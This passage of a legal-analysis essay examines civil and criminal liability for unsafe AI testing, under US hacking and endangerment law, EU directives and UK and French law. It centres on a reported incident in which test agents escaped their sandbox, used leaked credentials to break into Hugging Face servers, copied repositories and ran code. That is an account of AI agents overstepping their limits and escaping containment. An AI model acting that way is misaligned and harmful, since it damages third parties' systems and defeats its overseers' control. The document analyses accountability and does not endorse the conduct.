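He thinks negligence would encourage the comprehensive regime as well, but his figures don't support this. A developer with the basic regime faces an expected loss of at most $50 million, and moving to the comprehensive one costs another $190 million. Negligence does better than strict liability here, but it still doesn't give the developer enough reason to adopt the comprehensive regime. The argument matters less for a developer worth more than $200 billion, which could pay for the whole disaster and would therefore have good reason to choose the comprehensive regime under strict liability.

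Ramakrishnan's most worrying point, which applies to both rules, is that a lab that investigates a risk creates more evidence against itself than one that doesn't. A plaintiff can use the lab's records to prove that it knew about the danger, that its model caused the harm and that it deserves punitive damages. For example, the public learned a great deal about the July attack from OpenAI's August report, which also contains some of the best evidence that ordinary precautions would have prevented it.

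Negligence law also gives developers reasons to investigate, because failing to look for risks can be negligent and diligent testing helps a developer show that it was careful. But regulators can also require drug and car companies to investigate, and Ramakrishnan notes that American AI developers have no comparable regulator. He doesn't think strict liability would solve the problem, since evidence of bad conduct would still increase damages. He concludes that governments need to oversee how developers investigate risks before anything goes wrong.

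Aviation law offers a partial remedy. Federal law bars plaintiffs from using the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports in suits for damages, so the board can look for causes without its reports becoming evidence for plaintiffs. No similar rule protects an AI company's own report on a model's escape.

### The EU's liability directives

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive will apply a form of strict liability to AI products. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly counts software, including AI, as a product. An injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but need not show that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and presume a defect if it refuses. They can also presume a defect or causation when technical complexity makes proof excessively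 difficult and the claim is probably right.

These rules would help someone injured by a released AI system far more than they would have helped Hugging Face. Only individuals can claim under the directive, and it doesn't cover property or data used only for professional purposes. It also doesn't cover models that never reach the market, such as OpenAI's prototype. In most member states, a manufacturer can escape liability by showing that scientific knowledge at the time couldn't have revealed the defect. This defence seems well suited to surprising AI behaviour.

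The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have suited victims of unsafe training better. It would have kept national fault rules but made them easier to use. Courts would in some cases have presumed that a defendant's breach of a duty of care caused the AI's harmful output, and could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. Kierans and colleagues quote its definition of a duty of care as "a required standard of conduct" set by national or EU law, which suggests that voluntary commitments wouldn't have counted by themselves. The Commission abandoned the proposal in early 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement.

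Claims over unsafe training depend on national law, which in some countries is more favorable to claimants than American law. French law requires anyone whose fault causes a loss to compensate for it, and has no general bar on recovering purely financial loss. It also makes the keeper of a thing strictly liable for damage the thing causes, although whether an AI model counts as a thing is unsettled.

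## Computer hacking law when the intruder is an AI agent

A person who used leaked credentials to break into Hugging Face's servers would have committed a federal crime. OpenAI's agents did much the same thing, but the main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), generally requires that someone intended the break-in. Nothing in the public record suggests that anyone at OpenAI intended one.

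### What the Act punishes

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), 18 U.S.C. § 1030, covers almost any computer connected to the internet, and its definition of a "person" includes companies. Most of the relevant offences have two parts, getting into a computer and causing some result, and each part can require a different state of mind.

| Offence | Getting in | Result | Maximum prison term, first offence |
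|---|---|---|---|
| Obtaining information, (a)(2) | *Intentionally* accesses | Obtains information; no separate mental element | 1 year; 5 in aggravated cases, such as hacking for commercial advantage |
| Entering a non-public federal computer, (a)(3) | *Intentionally* accesses | None, if only the government uses the computer | 1 year |
| Computer fraud, (a)(4) | *Knowingly* accesses, *with intent to defraud* | Furthers the fraud and obtains something of value | 5 years |
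| Sending harmful code, (a)(5)(A) | No access needed; *knowingly* causes a transmission | *Intentionally* causes damage | 10 years with a listed harm, otherwise 1; longer for serious injury or death |
| Reckless damage, (a)(5)(B) | *Intentionally* accesses | *Recklessly* causes damage | 5 years with a listed harm, otherwise 1 |
| Damage without fault, (a)(5)(C) | *Intentionally* accesses | Causes damage and loss; no mental element | 1 year |

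The listed harms include losses of at least $5,000 in a year, damage to ten or more computers, physical injury and a threat to public health. Hugging Face's costs almost certainly passed $5,000.

"Damage" means impairing the integrity or availability of data or a system, so the copying of four repositories by OpenAI's agents isn't obviously damage. Running code on 41 servers is more likely to count as damage, if the code altered them. The information offence only requires the intruder to obtain information, not to cause damage.

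### Why recklessness about a break-in isn't enough

The CFAA's offence of reckless damage is a poor fit for unsafe training because recklessness is enough only for the damage, and the unauthorised access must be intentional. A man who deliberately logs into a hospital's network without permission, just to look around, and recklessly crashes a server commits the offence even if he meant no harm. An engineer who suspects that a test agent might get into the network, and runs the test anyway, does not commit it if the agent crashes the same server. The engineer was only reckless about the access, and the CFAA does not criminalise reckless access.

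Until 1986 the Act punished people who "knowingly" accessed a computer without authorisation. Congress changed this to "intentionally", and the Senate committee explained that the change was meant to target people with "a clear intent to enter" someone else's files, not those who got in by accident. A prosecutor could argue that developers intend whatever they are practically certain will happen, but the history of the Act suggests a stricter reading.

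*The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes a Justice Department policy that adds to the difficulty. Prosecutors must be ready to prove that the defendant, when acting, already knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. OpenAI's staff connected the activity to Hugging Face on 20 July, a week after the intrusion ended. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026), people familiar with the investigation told Reuters that OpenAI hadn't noticed the intrusion until after someone had notified the FBI. This reflects badly on the company's monitoring, but it is also decent evidence that nobody there intended the break-in.

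The remaining offences don't solve the problem. The offence of sending harmful code doesn't require access, but it does require someone to have intended the damage. Computer fraud requires an intent to defraud, and the agents were trying to cheat OpenAI, which had set the test.

### The argument for charging a developer

The lawyers Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish make the fullest case for liability in *AI Gone Rogue* (2026). They point out that a developer in OpenAI's position chose to switch off safeguards, gave a highly capable model the task of exploiting software, and left it a restricted connection to the internet. A prosecutor could call this reckless disregard of a known risk. In a letter to Sam Altman, Senator Josh Hawley also described as "reckless" OpenAI's failure to take more drastic action once researchers knew that agents had gone rogue (Axios' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into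 Hugging Face breach* (2026)).

These are good arguments about recklessness, but they leave out the first half of the offence, which requires that someone intentionally accessed Hugging Face's computers.

OpenAI told its agents to break into systems in the test, but that doesn't show an intention to access a computer *without* authorisation, because OpenAI had authorised the break-ins inside the test.

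Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, relies on the earlier warnings instead. He told Johnson that only the first company to suffer such an incident could say it didn't know what its agents could do, and that a repeat would be "at a minimum knowing". This is a fairly strong argument against a developer that claims surprise. However, a lab can know that its agents sometimes escape without knowing that a particular test will put one inside another company's server. Most of the access offences also require intention, so proving knowledge might not be enough.

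Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026) separates cases by what the operator asked for. If a user tells an agent to hack someone, the agent is a tool and the user is guilty. If the user gives a vague goal to an agent with known hacking skills, the user's guilt depends on whether the break-in was foreseeable enough to treat them as a knowing participant. The law firm considers cases hardest to prosecute when neither the agent's developer nor its operator authorised or anticipated the hack. Its example is a security agent that leaves the environment it was supposed to test, which is close to what happened in July.

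But the firm assumes in that example that there were no similar incidents before. Evidence that an operator ignored warnings or disabled controls could change its analysis, and OpenAI's staff had seen agents reach the internet in May. The firm also raises wilful blindness, which would help a case against a lab that told its staff not to read the logs. Wilful blindness can substitute for knowledge, but it is much less clear that it can substitute for intention.

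Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate hearing that if you replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the reports on the incident, they would read like an indictment containing a confession. That seems true, but the substitution adds a human intention, which prosecutors lack. If an employee had broken into Hugging Face, a court might treat that employee's intention as the company's. Ohm's comparison therefore supports changing the law more than it supports the claim that OpenAI broke it.

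### The argument against

Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that he "would not be looking at a CFAA charge as the statute exists today". He also doubted that amending the Act would help, because such laws are supposed to be technology-neutral.

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, also doesn't expect a criminal case to succeed. He told the news agency AFP that the company would have to be at least reckless, which he defined as being "substantially certain the crime would occur" and going ahead anyway (Asharq Al-Awsat's *When Rogue AI Launches a Cyberattack, Who Is Legally Responsible?*). That is a demanding definition of recklessness, closer to what criminal lawyers usually call knowledge. Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, doubts that courts are ready to find criminal intent in anything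 that isn't human. In eNCA's copy of the same article, *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*, he discusses negligence and strict liability as the likelier routes.

On the facts known so far, the sceptics are probably right. Courts also tend to resolve real doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour, and no court has yet decided how to measure intent when an AI system causes an intrusion.

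The case would be much stronger if a researcher watching a test saw that an agent had got into another company's server and, though able to stop the run, let it continue for six hours because the results were interesting. A jury could reasonably find that the researcher intended the access from that moment, or at least had adopted it. The timing of each alert therefore matters a great deal. California alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped, and ignoring them would be much stronger evidence of intent than missing them.

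### Morris and Bowen

In *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, Schneier (2026) asks why prosecutors aren't charging OpenAI under the CFAA and how the incident differs from the Morris worm, another experiment that escaped.

In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer. He wanted it to spread widely without anyone noticing, but it multiplied far faster than he expected and crashed machines at universities, military sites and medical research centres. At trial he argued that the government had to prove he intended the harm. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), the Second Circuit held that the government only had to prove he intended the unauthorised access, and upheld his conviction. He received three years of probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

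Cohen and colleagues cite the case because Morris's program did its damage without further direction from him. It helps prosecutors on one point, because it shows that a defendant needn't choose each target or order each step. But Morris wrote his program to enter computers he had no permission to use, and lost control only of its speed and effects. OpenAI, by contrast, meant its agents to stay inside the test. A closer comparison would be a student who tried out a worm on a sealed network and saw it leak, and *Morris* doesn't decide that case.

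*Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021) has the same limitation. According to Cohen and colleagues, a carmaker accessed a vehicle's system through a remote software update and caused damage it hadn't intended. A federal court in Georgia found that the plaintiff had adequately alleged the intent that the CFAA requires. The court ruled early in the case and assumed the allegations were true. More importantly, the carmaker meant to access the car when it sent the update.

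Together, the two cases could create a real legal risk for a developer that deliberately sends agents into outside systems. For example, a lab might tell agents to collect training data from behind a login it has no permission to use. If the agents crashed the site, the lab couldn't escape liability under the CFAA by saying it only wanted the data.

### Suing under the Act

Section 1030(g) lets anyone who suffers damage or loss from a violation sue for compensation and a court order. A plaintiff normally qualifies by showing at least $5,000 of loss in a year. Injury, interference with medical care, a threat to public health or safety, or damage to certain federal computers also qualifies. Damage to ten or more computers can make a crime more serious but doesn't qualify a plaintiff to sue.

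The Act defines loss broadly, to include the cost of responding to the intrusion, assessing the damage and restoring systems, and revenue lost because of an interruption. In this respect, hacking law is more useful to Hugging Face than negligence law, which often excludes purely financial loss. Hugging Face has two years to sue from the intrusion or the discovery of the damage, so it could wait until July 2028.

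A civil plaintiff still has to prove a violation, including intentional access, though to a lower standard of proof than in a criminal case. The section also bars claims for the "negligent design or manufacture" of software. OpenAI could argue that this bar covers a complaint about a leaky sandbox. Hugging Face could reply that it objects to how OpenAI ran a test, not to how anyone designed a product. That reply seems right, but Hugging Face would still have to prove intentional access.

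The closest civil case so far concerns Comet, Perplexity's AI browser, which shopped on Amazon using logins customers had given it. The law firm Alston & Bird read a trial court's injunction against Perplexity as a sign that judges would apply existing doctrine to agents and focus on the company that deployed them. Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* reports that on 5 August 2026 an appeals court held that Amazon was unlikely to succeed on its claim under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). Comet acted for human users, so neither ruling settles much about agents that break into computers without being told to.

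Hugging Face chose to work with OpenAI. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, told CNN on 31 July that the attack was a crime but that the company didn't want to sue. He said that AI needed more collaboration than conflict, and that a "tiny startup" of about 200 people lacked the legal resources for litigation and didn't want to spend its time on it (Novak (2026), in *Hugging Face Doesn't Want to Sue OpenAI. It Does Want $100 Million*).

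Delangue had asked OpenAI for the agents' full execution traces, which record what they did, and for $100 million of computing power so that the Hugging Face community could build cyber defences. According to *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI had agreed to neither request by 27 July. It is unclear whether OpenAI later provided the computing power.

Delangue's request makes financial sense. Section 1030(g) limits damages to economic losses when a plaintiff qualifies to sue only through the $5,000 loss threshold. If the intrusion cost Hugging Face $5 million, a complete win in court would recover a twentieth of what he asked for, after years of dispute with a company he described as a good partner.

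### California's broader wording

California's hacking statute might fit the July incident better. It covers a person who knowingly and without permission accesses a computer system or causes someone or something else to access it. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), the nonprofit that sued OpenAI on 29 September, relies on the second ground. According to Bot Mutiny, LASST also alleges that OpenAI took data and introduced a "computer contaminant" into Hugging Face's systems.

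A developer that runs agents plausibly "causes" their access, so LASST doesn't have to treat the agents' acts as the company's own. Knowledge is also a less demanding standard than intention, so Kajunju's point about repeated incidents is more useful here than under the CFAA. LASST alleges that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were out of control before the attack (Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*). But OpenAI could accept that some staff knew about agents on the internet and still deny that anyone knew they would enter Hugging Face. California's ban on blaming an autonomous AI removes a defence, but the plaintiff must still prove knowledge.

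LASST is seeking an order barring OpenAI, including the agents it builds, from accessing computers without authorisation (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). It is not seeking damages. Its complaint lists other intrusions, including one in May at RubyGems, which distributes software packages, as evidence that another escape is likely. OpenAI calls the suit meritless, but says that the Hugging Face incident was serious and that it has taken a series of actions in response. The order would mostly repeat existing law, but OpenAI would risk contempt proceedings if it violated the order.

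### What federal authorities have done

President Trump had told prosecutors to prioritise AI-enabled hacking a month before the attack. Section 4 of *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), the June order that set up voluntary reviews of new models, directs the attorney general to "prioritize the enforcement" of the CFAA and the laws on identity fraud and wire fraud against anyone who "utilizes AI to illegally access or damage a computer". It specifically mentions people who use AI agents to take data unlawfully for a later criminal or unlawful purpose.

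Cohen and colleagues seem to overstate the order's effect when they say that companies testing agents with reduced safeguards may now face liability that didn't exist a few months earlier. The order applies to people who access computers "illegally", and a president can't make conduct illegal by telling prosecutors to prioritize it. At most, a lab that has already broken the law is now more likely to face charges. The order also creates no enforceable rights, so a victim couldn't use it to force a prosecution.

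Federal authorities hadn't announced an investigation by 24 September, according to ABC News' *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (2026), and there was no report that they had formally declined a case. FBI Director Kash Patel suggested to Congress that the bureau would focus on people who create models "with the intention to commit a criminal act". He added that the government can't punish someone who lawfully created something that a criminal later took and changed. That concern is reasonable for released models, but no criminal took OpenAI's prototype. Attorney General Todd Blanche said more generally that his department would investigate anyone associated with AI who violates criminal law.

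Hugging Face's decision not to sue doesn't bind prosecutors. If they investigate, the most useful evidence will probably be internal messages showing what staff expected to happen when they restarted the tests on 7 July. Cohen and colleagues advise companies to document their risk assessment before reducing any safeguard, because they can use the record to rebut a charge of recklessness. Prosecutors could also use that record to convict a company that wrote down the danger and ignored it.

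### The United Kingdom's Computer Misuse Act

British law leaves much the same gap. Under section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990, a person commits an offence by causing a computer to perform a function with intent to secure access to a program or data. The access must be unauthorised, and the person must know this at the time. Running an agent causes a computer to perform a function, so the physical part of the offence is easier to prove than under the CFAA, but intent and knowledge are just as hard to prove.

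The Act also has recklessness offences. Section 3 covers reckless impairment of a computer and carries up to ten years in prison. Section 3ZA, added in 2015, covers acts that cause or risk serious damage and carries up to life imprisonment in the worst cases. But both require the person to know that the act was unauthorised. A lab that hoped its sandbox would contain its agents, and honestly believed they were attacking only test machines, would probably have a defence. The Act gives victims no civil claim like the one in section 1030(g).

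Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) concludes that the July incident appears to lack the intent that section 1 requires. The law firm asks whether Britain should make it an offence to negligently or recklessly release a system that can cause real-world cyber harm. "Release" would need a broad definition, because OpenAI never released the prototype and the agents got out during a test.

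The offence's scope would also depend on whether it required recklessness or only negligence. A recklessness offence could cover a lab that restarts a dangerous test after its staff have seen agents escape. A negligence offence could also cover mistakes like the misunderstanding that left Anthropic's test environments unsealed, but criminalising those seems harsh unless the penalties were small.

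## Reckless endangerment and manslaughter

Offences that protect life depend on whether someone's conduct killed people or put them in danger. Recklessness is usually enough, whereas hacking law mostly depends on whether someone meant to enter a computer. Prosecutors can charge manslaughter only after someone has died. Endangerment offences punish the danger itself, so in principle they could apply to a training run that hasn't hurt anyone.

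No prosecutor appears to have charged an AI developer with reckless endangerment or manslaughter over training or testing. Florida is investigating OpenAI over a shooting, but that inquiry concerns a released product.

### Reckless endangerment

Many American states have borrowed from the Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in 1962. Under the code, a person commits reckless endangerment by recklessly doing something that "places or may place" someone else in danger of death or serious injury. Pennsylvania's statute, *Recklessly endangering another person*, uses the same words. The maximum sentence in Pennsylvania is two years in prison.

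Someone who fires a rifle down a busy street commits reckless endangerment even if the bullet hits no one. But the danger has to be real. In *Commonwealth v. Trowbridge* (1978), a Pennsylvania appeal court held that pointing an unloaded gun at someone wasn't enough, because it only looked dangerous.

To be reckless under the code, ignoring the risk must also be a "gross deviation" from how a law-abiding person would behave, so ordinary carelessness doesn't qualify.

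Some states set a stricter test. Under the New York Penal Law, the misdemeanour of *Reckless endangerment in the second degree* requires a "substantial risk" of serious injury. The felony of *Reckless endangerment in the first degree* requires a "grave risk of death" and circumstances that show a depraved indifference to human life.

California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, has no general endangerment offence, only specific ones such as reckless driving and child endangerment. A prosecutor in another state would have to explain why the state has jurisdiction over a test conducted in San Francisco, probably by arguing that the test endangered that state's residents.

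### Pennsylvania's offence of risking catastrophe

Pennsylvania also has a more serious offence that seems, at first sight, to fit AI. Under the Pennsylvania Statutes, anyone who recklessly creates a risk of catastrophe by using fire, explosives or other listed "dangerous means" commits a felony, punishable by up to seven years in prison. The list includes floods, collapsing buildings, poison gas and radioactive material, and ends with "any other means of causing potentially widespread injury or damage".

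The best-known case is *Commonwealth of Pennsylvania v. Eli Karetny*, which the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania decided in 2005. Eli Karetny and Michael Asbell ran a nightclub on a pier in Philadelphia. In 1995 engineers told them to rebuild the pier. They chose a cheaper repair and stopped monitoring the structure that December because of the cost. When an engineer again recommended monitoring in 1999, Asbell replied that it wouldn't reveal anything he didn't "already know".

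On 18 May 2000 another engineer told both men that the pier would probably collapse that night between 8 and 9 o'clock. The club stayed open, and staff covered the cracks with metal plates. The pier fell into the river at about 8 p.m., killing three women and injuring 43 other people.

Two lower courts threw out the catastrophe charge. The trial judge thought prosecutors had to show "a particular type of an act", and the owners had mostly failed to close a dangerous building. The state's highest court reinstated the charge. It decided only that there was enough evidence to try the men, not that they were guilty.

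This offence doesn't require a death either. ELR's *Commonwealth v. Scatena* (1985) summarises a case in which men dumped large amounts of hazardous waste into an abandoned mine that drained into a major public water supply. The court upheld their convictions because they had created a risk of widespread harm, and it didn't matter that the government had contained much of the pollution. By the same reasoning, a developer whose agents endangered the public couldn't defend itself by arguing that the victim had caught them in time.

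The closest attempt to extend the offence to a new technology concerns climate change. In *Causing or Risking Climate Catastrophe*, Regunberg, Braman and Arkush (2025) argue that fossil fuel companies committed the offence because they had long known that their products would cause what the companies called "globally catastrophic" warming. The Allegheny Front's *Climate change attorneys say a Pa. statute could be used to prosecute* reports that several litigators thought prosecutors would be hard to persuade. An oil industry spokesperson dismissed such efforts as "unserious distractions".

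The climate argument has better evidence of harm than an argument about AI would, because scientists can measure warming. But no single oil company causes a given flood, whereas one developer's model could conceivably cause a disaster by itself.

According to The Allegheny Front, only five other states, including New Jersey, have an offence similar to Pennsylvania's. The Maine Legislature's *Causing a catastrophe* requires an actual catastrophe. Its list of means includes any "virus or other biological agent", which would cover a pathogen designed with a model's help but presumably not a computer virus.

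### Training a model that its maker calls potentially catastrophic

Suppose a developer says publicly that its next model could contribute to a catastrophe, then trains it anyway. Whether the developer has committed the crime of reckless endangerment, or of risking catastrophe, depends on who is in danger, how likely the harm is, how it would happen and whether the benefits justify the risk.

Prosecutors need to show a plausible way for the training run to lead to somebody's injury, but they don't have to name a victim in advance. Nothing public suggests that OpenAI's agents put anyone's life at risk when they broke into Hugging Face. The case would be different if they had shut down a hospital's computers. In June 2024 criminals attacked Synnovis, a company that runs blood tests for London hospitals, and one of the hospital trusts later concluded that the resulting delays had contributed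 to a patient's death.

The law sets no number for a "substantial" risk. A 1% chance of killing a bystander is surely substantial if someone takes it for fun, but surgeons routinely accept higher risks for good reasons. If a developer's own staff estimated that a training run had a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing a million people, the expected toll would be 1,000 deaths. A jury might well find that risk substantial even though the disaster was unlikely.

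But as far as anyone knows, no developer has an estimate like that for a particular run, and it isn't clear that anyone could produce a reliable one. Dario Amodei's 25% figure isn't about any particular run.

Recklessness requires the defendant to have noticed the risk, and a developer's public warnings are good evidence that it did. A prosecutor could, for example, rely on a description of the danger in the developer's share prospectus. An executive who sincerely believes that the danger is not real is probably negligent at worst. This is an awkward result because it favours companies that refuse to think about the problem.

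Unlike reckless endangerment, Pennsylvania's catastrophe offence can't be committed by just any means. A language model isn't an explosive, so prosecutors would have to rely on the phrase "any other means". Courts often read such a phrase in light of the list before it, and the specific items on this list are all physical forces or substances. Prosecutors' best reply is that a model could cause one of the listed disasters, for instance by opening a dam's floodgates. I expect a court would find this persuasive only if the developer had tested its agents somewhere with real access to the dam's controls.

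Finally, the risk must be unjustifiable. Developers can point to benefits such as new medicines and scientific discoveries, and some argue that if powerful AI is coming anyway, careful companies should build it first. The second argument is weaker in court than in policy debates, because a driver in a street race can't defend himself by saying that a more dangerous driver would have taken his place. Still, a jury would probably hesitate to call all frontier AI development unjustifiable while governments are encouraging it.

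As with public nuisance, this defence is much weaker in a case about one test that the lab could have sealed cheaply.

### The argument that frontier development is already a crime

Some people who fear that AI could kill everyone argue that governments don't need a new law to stop it. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Recklessly endangering people's lives is a crime, even if nobody gets hurt.
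2. Shoddy work on something that lives depend on is a form of endangerment. Building a bridge from substandard materials is an example.
3. Frontier AI is something that lives depend on, because a malfunction could kill a huge number of people.
4. Developers' work is shoddy, because they build models that they can't reliably control.
5. Developers are therefore already committing a crime.

The first premise is true in many states, but not in California. The pier case supports the second premise. The fourth premise is fairly convincing for the July tests, when OpenAI's staff had already seen agents reach the internet. It is harder to establish for every training run at every company.

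The argument depends most on the third premise. Supporters can cite suicides and murders that chatbots allegedly encouraged, or compare an AI agent to a dangerous animal whose owner doesn't restrain it. But those cases involve conversations with released products, so they are weak evidence that an unreleased model might escape and kill people by some other route.

Courts are wary of speculative danger, and endangerment cases usually involve things that have killed people before, such as guns, cars and crumbling buildings. A small change in the facts doesn't matter. If fleeing robbers endanger an unwilling passenger in a car, they would also endanger one in a van or a boat, even if no one had yet died that way in a boat. It is harder to decide how far the comparison extends. An escaped agent that disables a hospital would do much the same thing as human hackers have already done. But human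 extinction caused by a model has no precedent, and courts could never have one to rely on because no one would survive the first case.

Courts also tend to read criminal statutes narrowly. In *McBoyle v. United States* (1931), a man transported a stolen aeroplane across state lines. The law banned doing this with a stolen car, truck, motorcycle or "any other self-propelled vehicle not designed for running on rails". An aeroplane fits those words, but the Supreme Court held that the law covered only vehicles that travel on land. Pennsylvania's code is somewhat more favourable to prosecutors because it requires courts to follow the "fair import" of its terms, although a separate statute requires them to construe criminal laws strictly.

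*McBoyle* also rested on the fair-warning principle that people must be able to know in advance what the law forbids. In *Bouie v. City of Columbia* (1964), the Supreme Court applied it to two Black students who had refused to leave a drugstore's lunch counter during a sit-in. South Carolina's trespass law banned entering property after a warning to keep out, but the state's courts had extended it to people who stayed after being told to leave. The Supreme Court reversed the convictions because the students could not have foreseen that reading.

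Even if the court in the first prosecution of an AI developer agreed that an old endangerment law could cover model training, it might hold that the defendant had no way of knowing this. Later developers would have notice from that ruling.

The fair-warning objection has limits, though. Nobody needs a statute on software to know that recklessly endangering lives is a crime, and requiring prosecutors to prove recklessness protects people who didn't notice the danger. In *Commonwealth v. Hughes* (1976), Pennsylvania's highest court rejected a claim that the catastrophe offence was too vague.

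So the argument probably fails against frontier development as a whole. It has a better chance against a lab that keeps running a particular test after its staff have warned that agents could reach systems people's lives depend on.

### Two European rules on danger without injury

Section 3 of Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 is much broader than the American offences. It requires every employer to ensure, "so far as is reasonably practicable", that its business doesn't expose members of the public to health or safety risks. Breaking this duty is a crime even if nobody is injured, and prosecutors don't have to prove recklessness or intent.

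In 1993, the Court of Appeal upheld the conviction of London's Science Museum over poorly maintained cooling equipment containing the bacteria that cause Legionnaires' disease. Prosecutors did not have to prove that anyone had inhaled the bacteria, because the possibility of danger was enough. The risk must be real, however, and courts have rejected cases based on hypothetical risks. Once prosecutors prove that an employer exposed people to a risk, the employer must prove that it did everything reasonably practicable.

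Section 3 also applies outside factories. In 2007 a jury convicted London's Metropolitan Police of breaching it in the operation in which officers shot Jean Charles de Menezes, whom they had mistaken for a suicide bomber.

A lab in London that tested hacking agents on a network with a route to hospital systems could plausibly break section 3. The lab would then have to explain why it couldn't have closed the route. But the section covers only health and safety, so it doesn't apply to an intrusion that costs a company money but harms nobody. The Health and Safety Executive, which enforces the Act, doesn't appear to have used it against a frontier developer.

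France's endangerment offence, article 223-1 of its criminal code, is far narrower. It punishes someone who directly exposes another person to an immediate risk of death or permanent disability through a "manifestly deliberate" breach of a particular safety duty. That duty must come from a law or a government regulation.

A voluntary commitment therefore doesn't count, even if it is clear and the company breaks it deliberately. A binding rule must also apply to the people in danger. In January 2024 France's highest court threw out an endangerment charge against the cement company Lafarge, which had kept a factory running in Syria during the civil war, because French workplace law didn't cover the factory's Syrian workers.

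The EU AI Act imposes binding duties on developers, but French courts look for a precise rule, such as a speed limit. A general duty to assess and reduce systemic risks is probably too broad to qualify.

| Offence | Danger required | Fault required | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reckless endangerment (Pennsylvania) | Death or serious injury | Recklessness | 2 years in prison |
| Risking catastrophe (Pennsylvania) | Widespread injury or damage, by listed means | Recklessness | 7 years in prison |
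| Section 3 (Britain) | A real risk to the public's health or safety | None, but the employer can show that it did all that was reasonably practicable | 2 years in prison for an individual; unlimited fine |
| Article 223-1 (France) | Immediate risk of death or permanent disability | Deliberate breach of a duty in a law or regulation | 1 year in prison; €75,000 fine for a company |

The British rule fits unsafe training best. It doesn't require lawmakers to have foreseen the technology, and it requires the company, which holds most of the evidence, to show that it was careful. The French rule gives much fairer warning, but it doesn't cover a new danger until someone writes a specific rule about it.

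### When someone dies

If an unsafe test killed somebody, prosecutors would have more options. In the United States, involuntary manslaughter means killing someone unintentionally through recklessness or extreme carelessness. California requires only criminal negligence, which is judged by what a reasonable person would have realised, and the maximum sentence is four years. Luck therefore matters a great deal there, because a grossly careless test could be a felony if it kills a patient but might break no endangerment law if the patient survives unharmed.

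A defendant who knew of the danger could face a murder charge. Just Security describes *People v. Knoller*, in which a woman's two large dogs killed a neighbour in the hallway of their San Francisco apartment building. The dogs had been out of control or had threatened people and other dogs about 30 times before, and several people had warned her. California's Supreme Court held that second-degree murder requires a defendant to be aware that she is endangering someone's life, but not that death is highly probable.

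Those 30 incidents differ from the 80 losses of control that California alleges at OpenAI. The dogs had lunged at people and bitten one, but none of OpenAI's incidents is known to have threatened anyone's life.

Cases about products are less encouraging for prosecutors. Indiana charged Ford with reckless homicide after a Pinto's fuel tank caught fire and killed three people, alleging that executives had knowingly accepted a dangerous design to save money, but the jury acquitted the company. After a self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, prosecutors found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company and charged the backup driver, who had been distracted by a streaming device. When autonomous agents run a test overnight, there may be no human supervisor to charge.

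English law has a separate offence of gross negligence manslaughter, with a maximum sentence of life in prison. Prosecutors must prove that:

- the defendant owed the victim a duty of care and breached it;
- the breach caused the death;
- a reasonable person would have foreseen a serious and obvious risk of death;
- the breach was bad enough to be criminal.

*R v Rose* (2017) shows that the requirement of an obvious risk can protect someone who didn't check for it. An optometrist failed to examine the back of a boy's eyes properly during a routine test, and so missed signs of the condition that killed him five months later. The Court of Appeal quashed the optometrist's manslaughter conviction because the risk of death would have been obvious only if the examination had been done. A developer that skipped a safety test could make the same argument, but it would be far less convincing from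 one that ignored an alert it had already received.

Companies can also commit corporate manslaughter under a 2007 Act if the way they organise their activities causes a death and is a gross breach of a duty of care. Jurors may consider whether attitudes or accepted practices inside the company encouraged the failure, so evidence that executives pressed for faster tests after staff raised security concerns would be relevant. The penalty is an unlimited fine, and a judge can order the company to fix the problem and publicise its conviction.

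### PG&E and OceanGate

Two American disasters show how much depends on the type of evidence and on the exact law.

In November 2018 a worn metal hook broke on a Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) power line in northern California and started the Camp Fire, which destroyed most of the town of Paradise. The hook was nearly a century old. In June 2020 PG&E pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter and one of unlawfully causing a fire. Prosecutors could trace the deaths to the hook and show that PG&E had failed to inspect it properly.

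The fine was about $3.5 million, or roughly $41,000 per death, compared with the $13.5 billion that PG&E agreed to pay victims of several fires in its bankruptcy. Prosecutors charged no executives. When the fire began, PG&E was already on federal probation for crimes connected with a 2010 gas pipeline explosion that killed eight people. A conviction alone seems unlikely to deter a frontier developer with far more money very much.

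OceanGate is a closer match for a company that relies on voluntary standards. Its submersible, Titan, imploded in June 2023 on the way to the wreck of the Titanic, killing all five people aboard, including the chief executive, Stockton Rush. Ship operators commonly have an independent body certify that a vessel is safe. OceanGate refused to do this for Titan and argued publicly that outside certification would slow innovation.

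The US Coast Guard's 2025 report called the deaths preventable. It blamed the submersible's design, certification, maintenance and inspection, and a culture in which managers threatened to fire staff who raised safety concerns. Sensors had recorded signs of hull damage after a dive in 2022, but the company failed to act on them. The investigators found that Rush had been negligent and that they would have had grounds to refer him to the Justice Department if he had survived.

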